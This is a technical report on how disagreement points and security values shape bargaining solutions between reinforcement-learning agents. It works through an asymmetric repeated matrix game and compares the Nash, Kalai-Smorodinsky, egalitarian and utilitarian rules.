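# Disagreement Points and Security Values in Bargaining Among Learning Agents

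## The bargaining problem between learning agents

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more parties can gain by acting together in more than one way but disagree about which way is best. For example, a seller might accept as little as 80 for a used machine, and a buyer might pay up to 100. Any price between 80 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale, but each unit added to the price moves a unit from the buyer to the seller. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the situation its standard mathematical form, which consists of the payoffs the parties can reach by agreement and the payoffs they get without one. The payoffs without agreement are called the disagreement point, written d = (d1, d2) for two parties.

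The disagreement point d is easy to find for the buyer and the seller. If the talks fail, the seller keeps the machine and the buyer keeps the money. Nash limited his 1950 paper to cases like this, in which neither party can affect the other without the other's consent.

AI agents that share an environment are rarely in that position. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and then deploy those systems without coordinating. Each company is a principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The two agents keep affecting each other even without a deal, so what each earns in that case depends on how both behave, and somebody has to specify that behaviour. Most of the standard rules for picking a deal, known as bargaining solutions, measure each party's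 gain from the disagreement point, d, so a different d can produce a different deal. Yet *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback that the designer of a learning system must specify and "usually leaves implicit".

### Policies, values and stochastic games

The agents use reinforcement learning, adjusting their policies by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed. It may specify one action for each observation or assign a probability to each available action. Agent 1 follows policy π1 and agent 2 follows policy π2. Since each agent's reward depends on what both do, the value V_i(π1, π2) is the reward agent i can expect when the agents follow this pair of policies. The list (V1, V2) is the payoff profile of the two policies.

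The usual model of the environment is a stochastic game, also called a Markov game (Baumann, 2022, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*). It consists of a set of states, a transition rule, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At every step, both agents observe all or part of the state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then receives a reward that depends on the state and both actions, and the transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state. A stochastic game with only one agent is the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning, and one with a single state and a single step is a payoff table like that of the prisoner's dilemma.

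Play may never end, so the definition of V_i needs a convention for adding up rewards. Stastny and colleagues use discounting. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, and define V_i as the expected sum. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, instead let each round continue after every step with probability γ, which has the same effect within a round. They then repeat the game for infinitely many rounds and take the average payoff per round. The example below also uses the average per round.

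### The example game

Two players repeatedly play a game with a single state. Player 1 chooses C (cooperate), D (defect) or H (harm). Player 2 chooses C or D. In each cell, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 6, 7 | 2, 8 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 12, 4 | 4, 5 |
| **Player 1 plays H** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

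Player 1 raises its payoff from 6 to 12 by defecting against a cooperator, while player 2 gains only one unit by doing the same and lowers player 1's payoff by four. Only player 1 has the action H, which holds player 2 to 1, its lowest payoff in the table. Player 1 would earn more from D than from H in either column.

The example game is deliberately asymmetric. Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, for every attainable payoff profile (a, b), the profile (b, a) is also attainable. If the players in a symmetric game have a fair coin that both can see, the obvious solution is to toss it to decide who gets the better payoff, and every impartial standard of welfare recommends this. The example game lacks this solution because (12, 4) is attainable but (4, 12) is not.

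The feasible set contains every payoff profile that some joint behaviour can produce. The table gives five of them, and the players can produce others by mixing. If they play (C, C) in odd rounds and (D, C) in even rounds, they average (9, 5.5). A random draw that both players observe in each round can give the same long-run average. By changing the proportions, the players can reach any weighted average of the entries. They can reach nothing else, since any long-run average of rounds is itself a weighted average of table entries. Munoz de Cote and Littman use the same alternation argument for stochastic games, where the players switch between whole pairs of policies from one round to the next. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) proves that the feasible set of a repeated matrix game is exactly the set of these weighted averages, called the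 convex hull of the table's payoff pairs. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the example it is a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 1), (2, 8), (6, 7) and (12, 4), and the remaining entry, (4, 5), lies inside.

A payoff profile is on the Pareto frontier if no agent can gain without another losing. Here the frontier runs from (2, 8) through (6, 7) to (12, 4), in two straight segments. The short one, from (2, 8) to (6, 7), costs player 2 only one unit while player 1 gains four. The long one, from (6, 7) to (12, 4), follows the line

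u2 = 10 − u1/2,

where u1 and u2 are the two players' payoffs. Along it player 2 loses half a unit for every unit that player 1 gains. Agreements on the long segment have a simple reading. Player 2 cooperates in every round, and the players bargain over how often player 1 may defect: never at one end, always at the other. If player 1 cooperates in a fraction p of the rounds, the payoffs are (12 − 6p, 4 + 3p).

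Sensible bargainers would settle on the frontier, but they also need to know d to work out which parts of it are acceptable to both and where on it to settle. An agreement is individually rational if it gives every agent at least its disagreement payoff. Suppose, for illustration, that player 2 could count on 6 without a deal. It would then refuse every point on the long segment beyond (8, 6), which is two thirds of that segment, and player 1 could get at most 8. If player 2 could count on only 4, the whole segment would be acceptable to it, up to (12, 4).

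Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that this condition can replace Pareto optimality among the assumptions from which Nash derived his solution, and the solution stays the same. Roth calls the disagreement point the "status quo", a term that fits a buyer and a seller better than two agents whose situation changes as soon as either acts.

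### Clifton's framework

Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, sketches how principals might apply these ideas to learning agents. The sketch, Example 5.1.1, covers several earlier methods for getting reinforcement learners to cooperate.

This approach assumes that the principals have a model of the environment, so they can simulate what different pairs of policies would produce and bargain over which pair to deploy. They bargain by agreeing on a welfare function w, which gives each payoff profile a single score. The cooperative policies are the pair that maximises w. Each agent also has a switching rule, which checks for signs that the other agent has departed from its cooperative policy, and a punishment policy, which the agent adopts if the rule detects such signs. The switching rule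 can be as simple as comparing the other agent's last action with the agreed one. If agents cannot see each other's actions, the rule might check whether an agent's own average reward has fallen below the level expected under the agreement.

In the example game, principals who chose the plain sum of payoffs as their welfare function would instruct player 1 to defect and player 2 to cooperate in every round, for a total of 16, of which player 2 gets 4. Whether player 2's principal would agree to this depends on what player 2 would get without an agreement, which the sum does not include.

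Clifton lists the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian welfare functions. The utilitarian function is the sum of the agents' values. The other three include a baseline for each agent, V_i^d, which Clifton calls the disagreement point. This baseline may be either of two quantities.

- **The security value**, max over π_i of min over π_j of V_i, where j is the other agent. This is the most that agent i can guarantee itself whatever the other does.
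- **An estimate of the independent learning payoff**, which is what the agent earns when every agent learns to maximise its own reward and none has agreed to anything.

The security value is based on the assumption that the counterpart will do as much damage as it can, and it depends only on the rules and payoffs of the game. The independent learning payoff is based on a counterpart that pursues its own interests. It may also depend on the learning algorithms, which is presumably why Clifton speaks of an estimate. Clifton offers both in the agenda and does not choose between them.

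Experimenters could put off choosing a disagreement point for some time because, as Clifton notes, much of the early work on cooperation between reinforcement learners used the utilitarian sum. A follow-up, *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020), also used it, but had principals submit learning algorithms instead of finished policies. Each agent trained one policy to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards and another, for use as punishment, to minimise the other agent's reward. When two such agents met, they reached the best attainable total in both test games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a grid game about collecting coins. Neither game required a disagreement point to select the target, because the utilitarian sum does not use one and both games were symmetric, so an equal split was available. In an asymmetric game with any of the other three welfare functions,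 the agents cannot compute their cooperative policies until someone supplies the disagreement point, d.

### Breaking a deal and never making one

Clifton defines V_i^d as what agent i can expect to earn "if they deviate" from the pair of policies that maximises the welfare function. This is the payoff from breaking an agreement, which may differ from the payoff from never having made one.

Suppose the players of the example game have agreed on (C, C) in every round and player 1 switches to D. It earns 12 instead of 6 until player 2 notices, and after that it earns whatever player 2's punishment policy leaves it. The early gain doesn't affect a long-run average, but it does count when rewards are discounted. Player 1's payoff can depend on which agreement it broke, how quickly player 2 noticed and how harshly player 2 responds. If the talks had failed at the outset, there would have been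 no broken agreement to trigger punishment, and each player would have done whatever it does without a deal. Player 1's payoff from breaking an agreement therefore need not equal its payoff when talks fail.

Taken literally, the definition is also circular. Three of the four welfare functions need V_i^d to select a policy profile, but the definition needs that profile to determine the payoff from deviating. Clifton's two candidates, the security value and the independent learning payoff, avoid this problem because principals can compute either one without knowing the agreement. The security value fits the definition better. A deviator that responds optimally to the harshest possible punishment gets its security value as a long-run average, at least in finite two-player games with randomised strategies, so the security value is a reasonable measure of the payoff from deviating. The independent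 learning payoff instead measures what agents get if they never agreed to anything.

Later definitions mostly take the second view. Stastny and colleagues, including Clifton, define the disagreement value as what a player gets "when bargaining fails", and Baumann likewise refers to the payoffs if the parties cannot agree. Munoz de Cote and Littman call the pair of security values the "disagreement point", arguing that no rational player would agree to less. Their argument makes the security value a lower bound on any acceptable deal, but does not establish that the players would receive their security values if they failed to agree.

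Stastny and colleagues use another version of the disagreement point in their experiments. In one game, two players each choose between two options, earning (4, 1) if both pick the first, (2, 2) if both pick the second and nothing if their choices differ. The disagreement payoffs are (0, 0), which the players get when each insists on a different option. By randomising, the first player could guarantee 4/3 and the second 2/3. The choice of disagreement point matters little in the experiments, where the baseline only puts scores on a common scale, but as the starting point for an actual bargain, (0, 0) would be a different d from either of Clifton's.

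Strategic behaviour could also define the disagreement point d. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the agents choose a compromise without actually bargaining, so there are no talks whose failure could define d. The paper considers two substitutes. One is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can for itself given its beliefs about the others. The other is the threat point, which results when each side picks its no-deal behaviour to improve its share of the deal. The paper leaves the choice between them to future work.

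All of these readings of "no deal" are possible in the example game. It might mean that each player falls back on what it can guarantee itself, that both learn to maximise their own rewards, or that each commits in advance to the behaviour that would win it the best terms. It might also mean that one player leaves for another partner, in which case the relevant payoffs are not in the table. The first three readings treat the action H differently. If player 1 learns only from its own reward, it has no reason to play H, because D gives it a higher payoff in either column. But if player 2 wants a guarantee, it must still allow for H, and if player 1 wants a larger share, it can threaten to play H.

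## How four bargaining solutions use the disagreement point

The four welfare functions Clifton lists are bargaining solutions written in terms of the agents' values. In the formulas below, V_i − V_i^d is agent i's gain over its disagreement payoff. Theorists justify a solution by the axioms it satisfies, which are properties a reasonable rule should have. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, proves that the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are each the only rule that satisfies its own short list of axioms.

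### The formulas and their axioms

The Nash welfare function is the product of the two gains:

w = (V1 − V1^d) · (V2 − V2^d).

If the feasible set is convex, maximising this product is the only rule that satisfies all four of Nash's axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the agreement is on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the agents swap places, they get equal payoffs.
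- Scale invariance: multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes the units of the agreement but not the agreement itself.
- Contraction independence: if some alternatives disappear but the chosen agreement remains feasible, it remains the choice. Many authors call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that d is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line u1 + u2 = 2. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave (1, 1) as the only possible solution. By contraction independence, (1, 1) is still the solution when the extra points are removed.

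Kıbrıs maximises the product of the gains over individually rational agreements only, a condition that Clifton's table leaves out. Without it, the formula can select an outcome that is worse than d for both players, since two losses also have a positive product. In the example game with d = (6, 6), a value chosen only for illustration, the best agreement that benefits both players is (7, 6.5), with a product of 0.5. The profile (3, 1) is worse than d for both, yet its product is 15. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot, McKee and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is defined only when every gain is positive. The logarithm also makes the objective concave, so gradient ascent can find the maximum.

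The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also uses an ideal point, which lists the best payoff each agent could hope for. Clifton defines it as V_i* = max over π1 and π2 of V_i. The solution is the best agreement at which the agents' gains stand in the same ratio as their largest possible gains:

(V1 − V1^d) / (V2 − V2^d) = (V1* − V1^d) / (V2* − V2^d).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from d to the ideal point. Clifton turns this into a welfare function by maximising V1² + V2² and subtracting infinity whenever the payoffs are off this line. The squares work for positive payoffs but not for negative ones. In the agenda's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. With d = (−2, −2), any agreement with equal payoffs is on the line. The sum of squares is 2 when each player gets −1 and 4.5 when each gets −1.5, so the function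 ranks the worse agreement higher. Maximising V1 + V2 under the same condition avoids the problem.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that agent i not lose when the feasible set grows without changing the best payoff the other agents can get. Clifton's caption describes the axiom more loosely, as everyone being at least as well off when there are more resources, which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not guarantee. If the outcome (12, 4) were missing from the example game, the solution at d = (0, 0) would give player 2 a payoff of 7.16. Adding (12, 4) raises player 1's best payoff from 6 to 12 and lowers player 2's payoff to 5.71.

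Garrido-Merchán wrongly lists the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as not scale invariant. Changing the units of an agent's payoffs multiplies the agent's gain and its largest possible gain by the same factor, so the solution still selects the same agreement.

The egalitarian welfare function is the smaller of the two gains:

w = min{V1 − V1^d, V2 − V2^d}.

The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point, which usually means giving both the largest equal gain possible. Kıbrıs characterises it by symmetry, strong monotonicity, translation invariance and a weak form of Pareto optimality, under which no other agreement is better for every agent. Strong monotonicity, the property in Clifton's caption, means that no agent loses when the feasible set grows. Translation invariance means that adding a constant to an agent's payoffs, including its disagreement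 payoff, does not affect the agreement.

Multiplying an agent's payoffs does change the egalitarian solution. Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1. The Union wants a low tariff and the candidate a high one, and both the Nash and the egalitarian solution set it at 1/2. If the Union's payoffs are doubled by using units half as large, the Nash tariff is still 1/2 but the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3. A principal can double every reward in its agent's training without changing which policy is optimal for that agent, so using the egalitarian solution requires prior agreement on units. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, defends comparing different parties' payoffs because arbitrators do so all the time, as when they argue that one party's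 loss is less serious than another's.

The utilitarian welfare function, V1 + V2, has no disagreement point. Adding one would not change which agreement it selects, because subtracting V1^d + V2^d lowers every agreement's score by the same amount. As Kıbrıs notes, the rule can therefore select an agreement that leaves an agent worse off than no deal. The rule also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. If player 2's payoffs in the example game were three times as large, it would select mutual cooperation instead of (12, 4).

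Kıbrıs suggests restricting the utilitarian rule to individually rational agreements, which brings d back as a constraint. In the example game, d2 then has no effect until it exceeds 4. Between 4 and 7, player 2 gets exactly d2 and player 1 gets 20 − 2·d2, so each unit added to d2 lowers player 1's payoff by two units.

### How the agreement moves with d

The effect of d is easiest to calculate when the frontier is a straight line, u2 = a − b·u1. Here b is the rate of exchange, the number of units player 2 gives up for each unit that player 1 gains. On the long segment of the example game, a = 10 and b = 1/2.

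The Nash solution maximises (u1 − d1)(a − b·u1 − d2). Setting the derivative with respect to u1 to zero gives

a − b·u1 − d2 = b·(u1 − d1), and so u1 = (a − d2 + b·d1) / (2b).

The egalitarian solution sets the two gains equal:

u1 − d1 = a − b·u1 − d2, and so u1 = (a − d2 + d1) / (1 + b).

Player 2's payoff follows from the equation of the frontier. Both results hold as long as the agreement they give lies on the segment.

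The Nash solution is the midpoint of the individually rational part of the line. At one end of that part, player 1 gets d1. At the other, it gets (a − d2)/b, the most it can have while player 2 still gets d2. Raising an agent's own disagreement payoff by one unit raises its payoff at one end by one unit and at the midpoint by half a unit, whatever the value of b. Under the egalitarian solution, raising d1 by one unit raises player 1's payoff by 1/(1 + b), which depends on the exchange rate b. The changes for the long segment are as follows.

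| | d1 rises by 1 | d2 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | u1 +0.5, u2 −0.25 | u1 −1, u2 +0.5 |
| **Egalitarian** | u1 +0.67, u2 −0.33 | u1 −0.67, u2 +0.33 |
| **Utilitarian, unrestricted** | no change | no change |

When b is below 1, a change in d1 moves the egalitarian agreement further than the Nash agreement, and a change in d2 moves the Nash agreement further. Both comparisons reverse when b is above 1. Under the Nash solution, player 1 here gains twice as much from lowering player 2's disagreement payoff by one unit as from raising its own by the same amount, while under the egalitarian solution it gains equally from either change.

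Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, consider an outside observer who wants to know which rule a group of bargainers follows. The observer sees how the parties divide money but does not know their utility functions. If the disagreement point is symmetric and the same in every case, any data that fit the Nash solution also fit the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, because all three require only that the parties' shares rise and fall together.

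### Kinks in the frontier

The Nash solution can stay at a corner of the frontier when d changes. The example game has a corner at (6, 7), where the rate of exchange jumps from 1/4 on the short segment to 1/2 on the long one. On a straight segment with rate of exchange b, the Nash solution makes player 2's gain equal to b times player 1's. The corner is the solution whenever the ratio of player 2's gain to player 1's there is between 1/4 and 1/2, because a move along either segment then lowers the product of the gains or leaves it unchanged to first order.

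Suppose d is (3, 6). At the corner, player 1 gains 3 and player 2 gains 1, a ratio of 1/3, so the Nash agreement is (6, 7). If player 1's disagreement payoff rises to 4, the ratio becomes 1/2 and the agreement is still (6, 7). The egalitarian solution does not depend on the rate of exchange. It follows the line from d along which both players gain equally. Raising player 1's disagreement payoff shifts that line, so the egalitarian agreement moves from (4.4, 7.4) to (5.2, 7.2).

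Learning agents with finitely many deterministic policies have many such corners if they reach other payoff profiles by mixing. When the Nash agreement is at a corner, some errors in estimating d leave it unchanged. The same error can change the agreement substantially on a straight stretch between corners, so corners do not generally protect against a bad estimate.

### Two versions of the ideal point

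In Clifton's ideal point, agent i's payoff is the most it could get from any pair of policies, including pairs that leave the other agent worse off than no deal. Kıbrıs, Bossert and Garrido-Merchán all use the usual definition, which counts only individually rational agreements. In *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Thomson (2022) treats the rule with the unrestricted maximum as a separate solution, named after Kalai and Rosenthal.

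In the usual version, d is the start of the line and also helps determine the ideal point at its end. Let d be (6, 4) in the example game. Player 2's highest payoff in the table is 8, but that outcome gives player 1 only 2, which player 1 would refuse. Player 2's highest payoff among the agreements player 1 would accept is 7, so the usual ideal point is (12, 7) and the agreement is (9, 5.5). With Clifton's ideal point, (12, 8), the agreement is (8.57, 5.71), which is slightly better for player 2.

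Clifton's version selects the same agreement at d = (0, 0) and d = (6, 4), because (6, 4) lies on the line from (0, 0) to (12, 8). Under the usual version, the agreement changes because player 1's higher disagreement payoff rules out player 2's best outcome. The usual version matches the Nash solution when the whole individually rational frontier is straight, as it is at d = (6, 4), because both select the midpoint.

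The argument for the usual version is that options an agent would veto should not affect the terms. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes them as outcomes that "cannot be reached by voluntary behavior". According to Rachmilevitch (2010), in *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, Kalai and Smorodinsky assumed this implicitly in their original paper. Clifton's version is easier to compute because principals can find V_i* without knowing d, by training both agents to maximise agent i's reward. The usual ideal point requires a constrained search, which they must repeat whenever their estimate of d changes. Either version is workable, but principals who agree on "Kalai-Smorodinsky" without specifying the version may compute different agreements from the same d.

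### Axioms about changes in d

The axioms of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky mostly concern changes in the feasible set. William Thomson proposed two axioms about changes in the disagreement point in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987). Disagreement point monotonicity requires that if an agent's disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes, that agent does not end up with less. The second, stronger axiom also requires that no other agent ends up with more.

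The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all satisfy the first axiom. With two agents, they also satisfy the stronger axiom, because on the frontier one agent can gain only if the other loses. Bossert reports that with three or more agents, only the egalitarian solution of the three always satisfies it. Under the other two, a rise in one agent's disagreement payoff can benefit another agent at the expense of a third. Engwerda and Douven (2007), in *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for the Nash solution to satisfy the stronger axiom for small changes in d.

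Rachmilevitch uses a strict version of the first axiom, under which an agent must gain when its disagreement payoff rises. The Nash solution violates this version at a corner such as (6, 7). Rachmilevitch proves that only the egalitarian solution satisfies the strict axiom along with Pareto optimality, symmetry, translation invariance and contraction independence. The proof covers two-agent problems where an agent can always give up some payoff to benefit the other.

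The main step of the proof assumes, for contradiction, that a rule gives both agents the same payoff x even though d1 is lower than d2. By contraction independence, shrinking the feasible set to a symmetric one that still contains (x, x) leaves the agreement at (x, x). Raising d1 to the level of d2 then makes the problem symmetric, so the agreement must again be (x, x). Agent 1's disagreement payoff has risen but its agreed payoff has not, which contradicts the strict axiom. Equal payoffs therefore require equal disagreement payoffs, and translation invariance extends this to equal gains in general.

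The strict axiom is less clearly desirable. It ensures that an agent with a better fallback always gets a better deal, but it also means an agent can always gain by improving its fallback, or by appearing to. Even the weaker axiom allows this on a straight frontier.

Another axiom, disagreement betweenness, concerns uncertainty about d. Suppose the principals know that d is one of two profiles, and their rule gives the same agreement for both. The axiom requires the rule to give that agreement for any weighted average of the two profiles as well. Rachmilevitch shows that the Nash and egalitarian solutions satisfy this axiom, while the usual Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can violate it even with two agents. Principals who use Kalai-Smorodinsky may therefore have to settle a question about d that would not affect the agreement under the other two rules.

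### The example game at d = (0, 0)

A designer who multiplies the agents' returns and maximises the product has chosen the Nash solution with d = (0, 0), even if the code never mentions a disagreement point. This is one way in which the fallback that Garrido-Merchán says a designer must specify remains implicit. In the example game, the four solutions at d = (0, 0) are:

| Solution | Agreement | Share of rounds in which player 1 cooperates |
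|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | (10, 5) | 1/3 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | (8.57, 5.71) | 4/7 |
| **Egalitarian** | (6.67, 6.67) | 8/9 |
| **Utilitarian** | (12, 4) | 0 |

Player 2 cooperates in every round under all four solutions. The Nash and egalitarian agreements follow from the formulas for a straight frontier, with a = 10, b = 1/2 and both disagreement payoffs at zero. The Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement is where the line from (0, 0) to (12, 8) meets the frontier. Both versions of the ideal point give the same agreement because no feasible outcome gives either player less than zero.

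The disagreement point d = (0, 0) lies outside this game's feasible set, because player 1 always averages at least 2 and player 2 at least 1. Kıbrıs's definition of a bargaining problem requires d to lie inside the feasible set.

Zero is the correct disagreement point in some settings. Garrido-Merchán's worked example divides a pie of size 1 between a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse one whose utility is the square root of its share. Neither gets any pie without a deal, so d is (0, 0). The risk-neutral agent gets 0.667 of the pie under the Nash solution and 0.618 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Li and colleagues test their agents on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide a pool of items and both score 0 if they fail to agree. Against people, the agent they selected for fairness averaged 5.98 points and its human partners averaged 7.39, for a Nash product of about 44. An agent trained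 by independent reinforcement learning averaged 6.50 points and its partners 5.86, for a product of about 38. These products measure gains over no deal because no deal is worth zero to both players.

In Li and colleagues' other test game, Colored Trails, players trade coloured chips that let them move towards a flag. Each player's payoff is its final score minus its starting score. This removes part of the baseline but perhaps not all, since a player whose original chips match its path can move closer to the flag without trading.

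Theorists often set d to (0, 0) too, as in the proof of Nash's theorem, but they first subtract the true disagreement payoff from every payoff. Leaving out the subtraction changes the problem. Suppose player 1's principal adds 6 to the player's reward in every round, whatever either player does. This bonus changes neither player's incentives. But if d stays at (0, 0), the product to maximise becomes (u1 + 6)·u2, where u1 and u2 are the original payoffs, and the agreement moves from (10, 5) to (7, 6.5). Player 1 loses three units of its original payoff because the bonus makes its returns look larger. If the designer subtracts the true disagreement payoffs, the bonus cancels out, since player 1 would receive it with or without a deal.

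## Security values as the disagreement point

Clifton's first candidate for agent i's disagreement payoff is its security value, the payoff it can guarantee itself:

v_i = max over π_i of min over π_j of V_i(π_i, π_j).

The inner minimum finds the counterpart policy that hurts a given π_i most, and the outer maximum picks the π_i with the best worst case. This report's sources call such a policy a maximin or defensive policy. Reversing the two operations gives the minimax value,

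min over π_j of max over π_i of V_i(π_i, π_j),

which is the lowest payoff to which the other agent can hold an agent that responds as well as it can. A policy that achieves this minimum is an attack policy. The minimax value is never below the security value, because agent i can always respond with its defensive policy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal in finite two-player games if the players can randomise.

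Security values have practical advantages as a baseline. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that a player needs only its own payoffs to find its maximin policy, but also needs the other player's payoffs to reason about a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's. A game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, but each player has only one security value. Linear programming can find that value in polynomial time in a finite two-player game, while nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium in general.

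### Computing the values

Let A(a, b) be agent i's payoff when it plays action a and the other agent plays b, and let x_a be the probability that agent i gives to action a. The security value is the solution of this linear program:

maximise v

subject to Σ_a x_a · A(a, b) ≥ v for every action b, with Σ_a x_a = 1 and every x_a ≥ 0.

The constraints cover only the other agent's single actions. If the other agent randomises, agent i's payoff is an average of its payoffs against those actions, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

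For player 1 in the example game, the constraints against C and D are

6x_C + 12x_D + 3x_H ≥ v and 2x_C + 4x_D + 3x_H ≥ v.

The left side of the second constraint is at most 4, which player 1 reaches by always playing D. The first constraint then allows v to be as high as 12, so the second one decides the answer and v1 = 4. Player 2 has three constraints, one for each of player 1's actions:

7y_C + 8y_D ≥ v, 4y_C + 5y_D ≥ v and y_C + y_D ≥ v.

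The left side of the last one always equals 1, since the two probabilities sum to 1. Player 2's security value is therefore 1, whatever it plays, and the disagreement point is d = (4, 1).

Neither player gains from randomising here, but players do in many other games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss a two-by-two game from John Harsanyi in which player 1's payoffs are 3 and 0 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. Always playing the first row guarantees 0, and always playing the second guarantees 1. Playing the first row a quarter of the time and the second row otherwise gives an expected payoff of 1.5 against either column, which is player 1's security value.

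A stochastic game requires more work because the players' actions also affect the next state. Lloyd Shapley's value iteration, from 1953, starts with a guess at the value of each state. For every state, it builds a payoff table in which each entry is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving that table's linear program gives a new estimate of the state's value, and each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. According to Munoz de Cote and Littman, the running time is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ), the size of the largest reward, and the inverse of the permitted error.

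### Why (4, 1) cannot happen

No pair of policies in the example game produces the payoffs (4, 1). Player 2 gets 1 only when player 1 plays H, and at least 4 otherwise. Player 2 can therefore average 1 only if player 1 plays H in essentially every round, which gives player 1 only 3. When player 1 averages 4, player 2 averages at least 4/3. The players reach this minimum by playing (H, C) in eight ninths of the rounds and (D, C) in the rest.

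The two security values rest on different assumptions. Player 1's value of 4 assumes that player 2 plays D to minimize player 1's payoff, while player 2's value of 1 assumes that player 1 plays H to minimize player 2's payoff. Each value is a payoff that one player can guarantee, but the pair is not a forecast of what happens if talks fail.

The bargaining solutions still work, because they use d only to measure gains and many feasible agreements improve on (4, 1) for both players. Kıbrıs's requirement that d be feasible would also hold if player 2 could throw away a third of a unit of payoff. The solutions select the following agreements, with the usual ideal point for Kalai-Smorodinsky.

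| Solution | Agreement at d = (0, 0) | Agreement at d = (4, 1) | Share of rounds in which player 1 cooperates at d = (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | (10, 5) | (11, 4.5) | 1/6 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | (8.57, 5.71) | (9.33, 5.33) | 4/9 |
| **Egalitarian** | (6.67, 6.67) | (8.67, 5.67) | 5/9 |
| **Utilitarian** | (12, 4) | (12, 4) | 0 |

With Clifton's version of the ideal point, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (9.09, 5.45). Player 1 does better under all three solutions that use d than it did when d was (0, 0), because its disagreement payoff has risen by four units and player 2's by only one.

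Much of player 1's advantage comes from H, an action it has no selfish reason to take. Without H, player 2 could guarantee itself 5 by playing D, so the disagreement point would be (4, 5) and the Nash agreement would be (7, 6.5). The mere availability of H therefore lowers player 2's payoff under the Nash solution by two units. This will be hard to accept for a principal who treats the disagreement point as a prediction, but not for one who treats it as a limit on how low an agent's payoff can be forced.

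Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove a general result that also separates incentives from security values. Adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on the other player's action does not change that player's best responses, and therefore does not change the game's equilibria, but it can change that player's security value. In the example game, paying player 2 four extra units whenever player 1 plays H would not change either player's incentives, but it would raise player 2's security value from 1 to 5.

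### When cautious play yields the security values

When two agents both play defensive policies, each gets at least its security value and may get more. In the example game, player 1's only defensive policy is D, while every policy of player 2 is defensive. The payoffs lie between (4, 5) and (12, 4), so player 2 gets at least four times its security value.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven give conditions under which this extra payoff disappears in two-player games. Every pair of defensive policies is a Nash equilibrium and gives payoffs of exactly (v1, v2) if and only if every defensive policy of each player is also an attack policy against the other. An attack policy limits the other player to at most its security value, and that player's defensive policy guarantees it at least that much. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, meet this condition. The example game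 does not, because player 1's defensive policy is D but its only attack policy is H.

A second condition covers some games in which the defensive policies are not an equilibrium. The game must have a quasi-strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player gives positive probability to every action that is a best response. Both players must receive exactly their security values in this equilibrium. They then also receive those values under every pair of defensive policies. The proof starts from the fact that a defensive policy must be a best response to the other player's equilibrium policy, so it can use only actions played in the equilibrium. Player i's defensive policy yields at least v_i against each of the other player's equilibrium actions, and the average of these payoffs under the other player's equilibrium policy is v_i, so each payoff equals v_i. The other player's defensive policy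 uses only those actions, so player i receives exactly v_i.

Since every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, it is enough to check that every equilibrium gives both players their security values. Harsanyi's game meets this condition. Its only equilibrium gives payoffs of (1.5, 1.6), which equal the security values, and the pair of defensive policies gives the same payoffs. The example game does not meet the condition, because its only equilibrium, (D, D), gives player 2 a total of 5 instead of the security value of 1.

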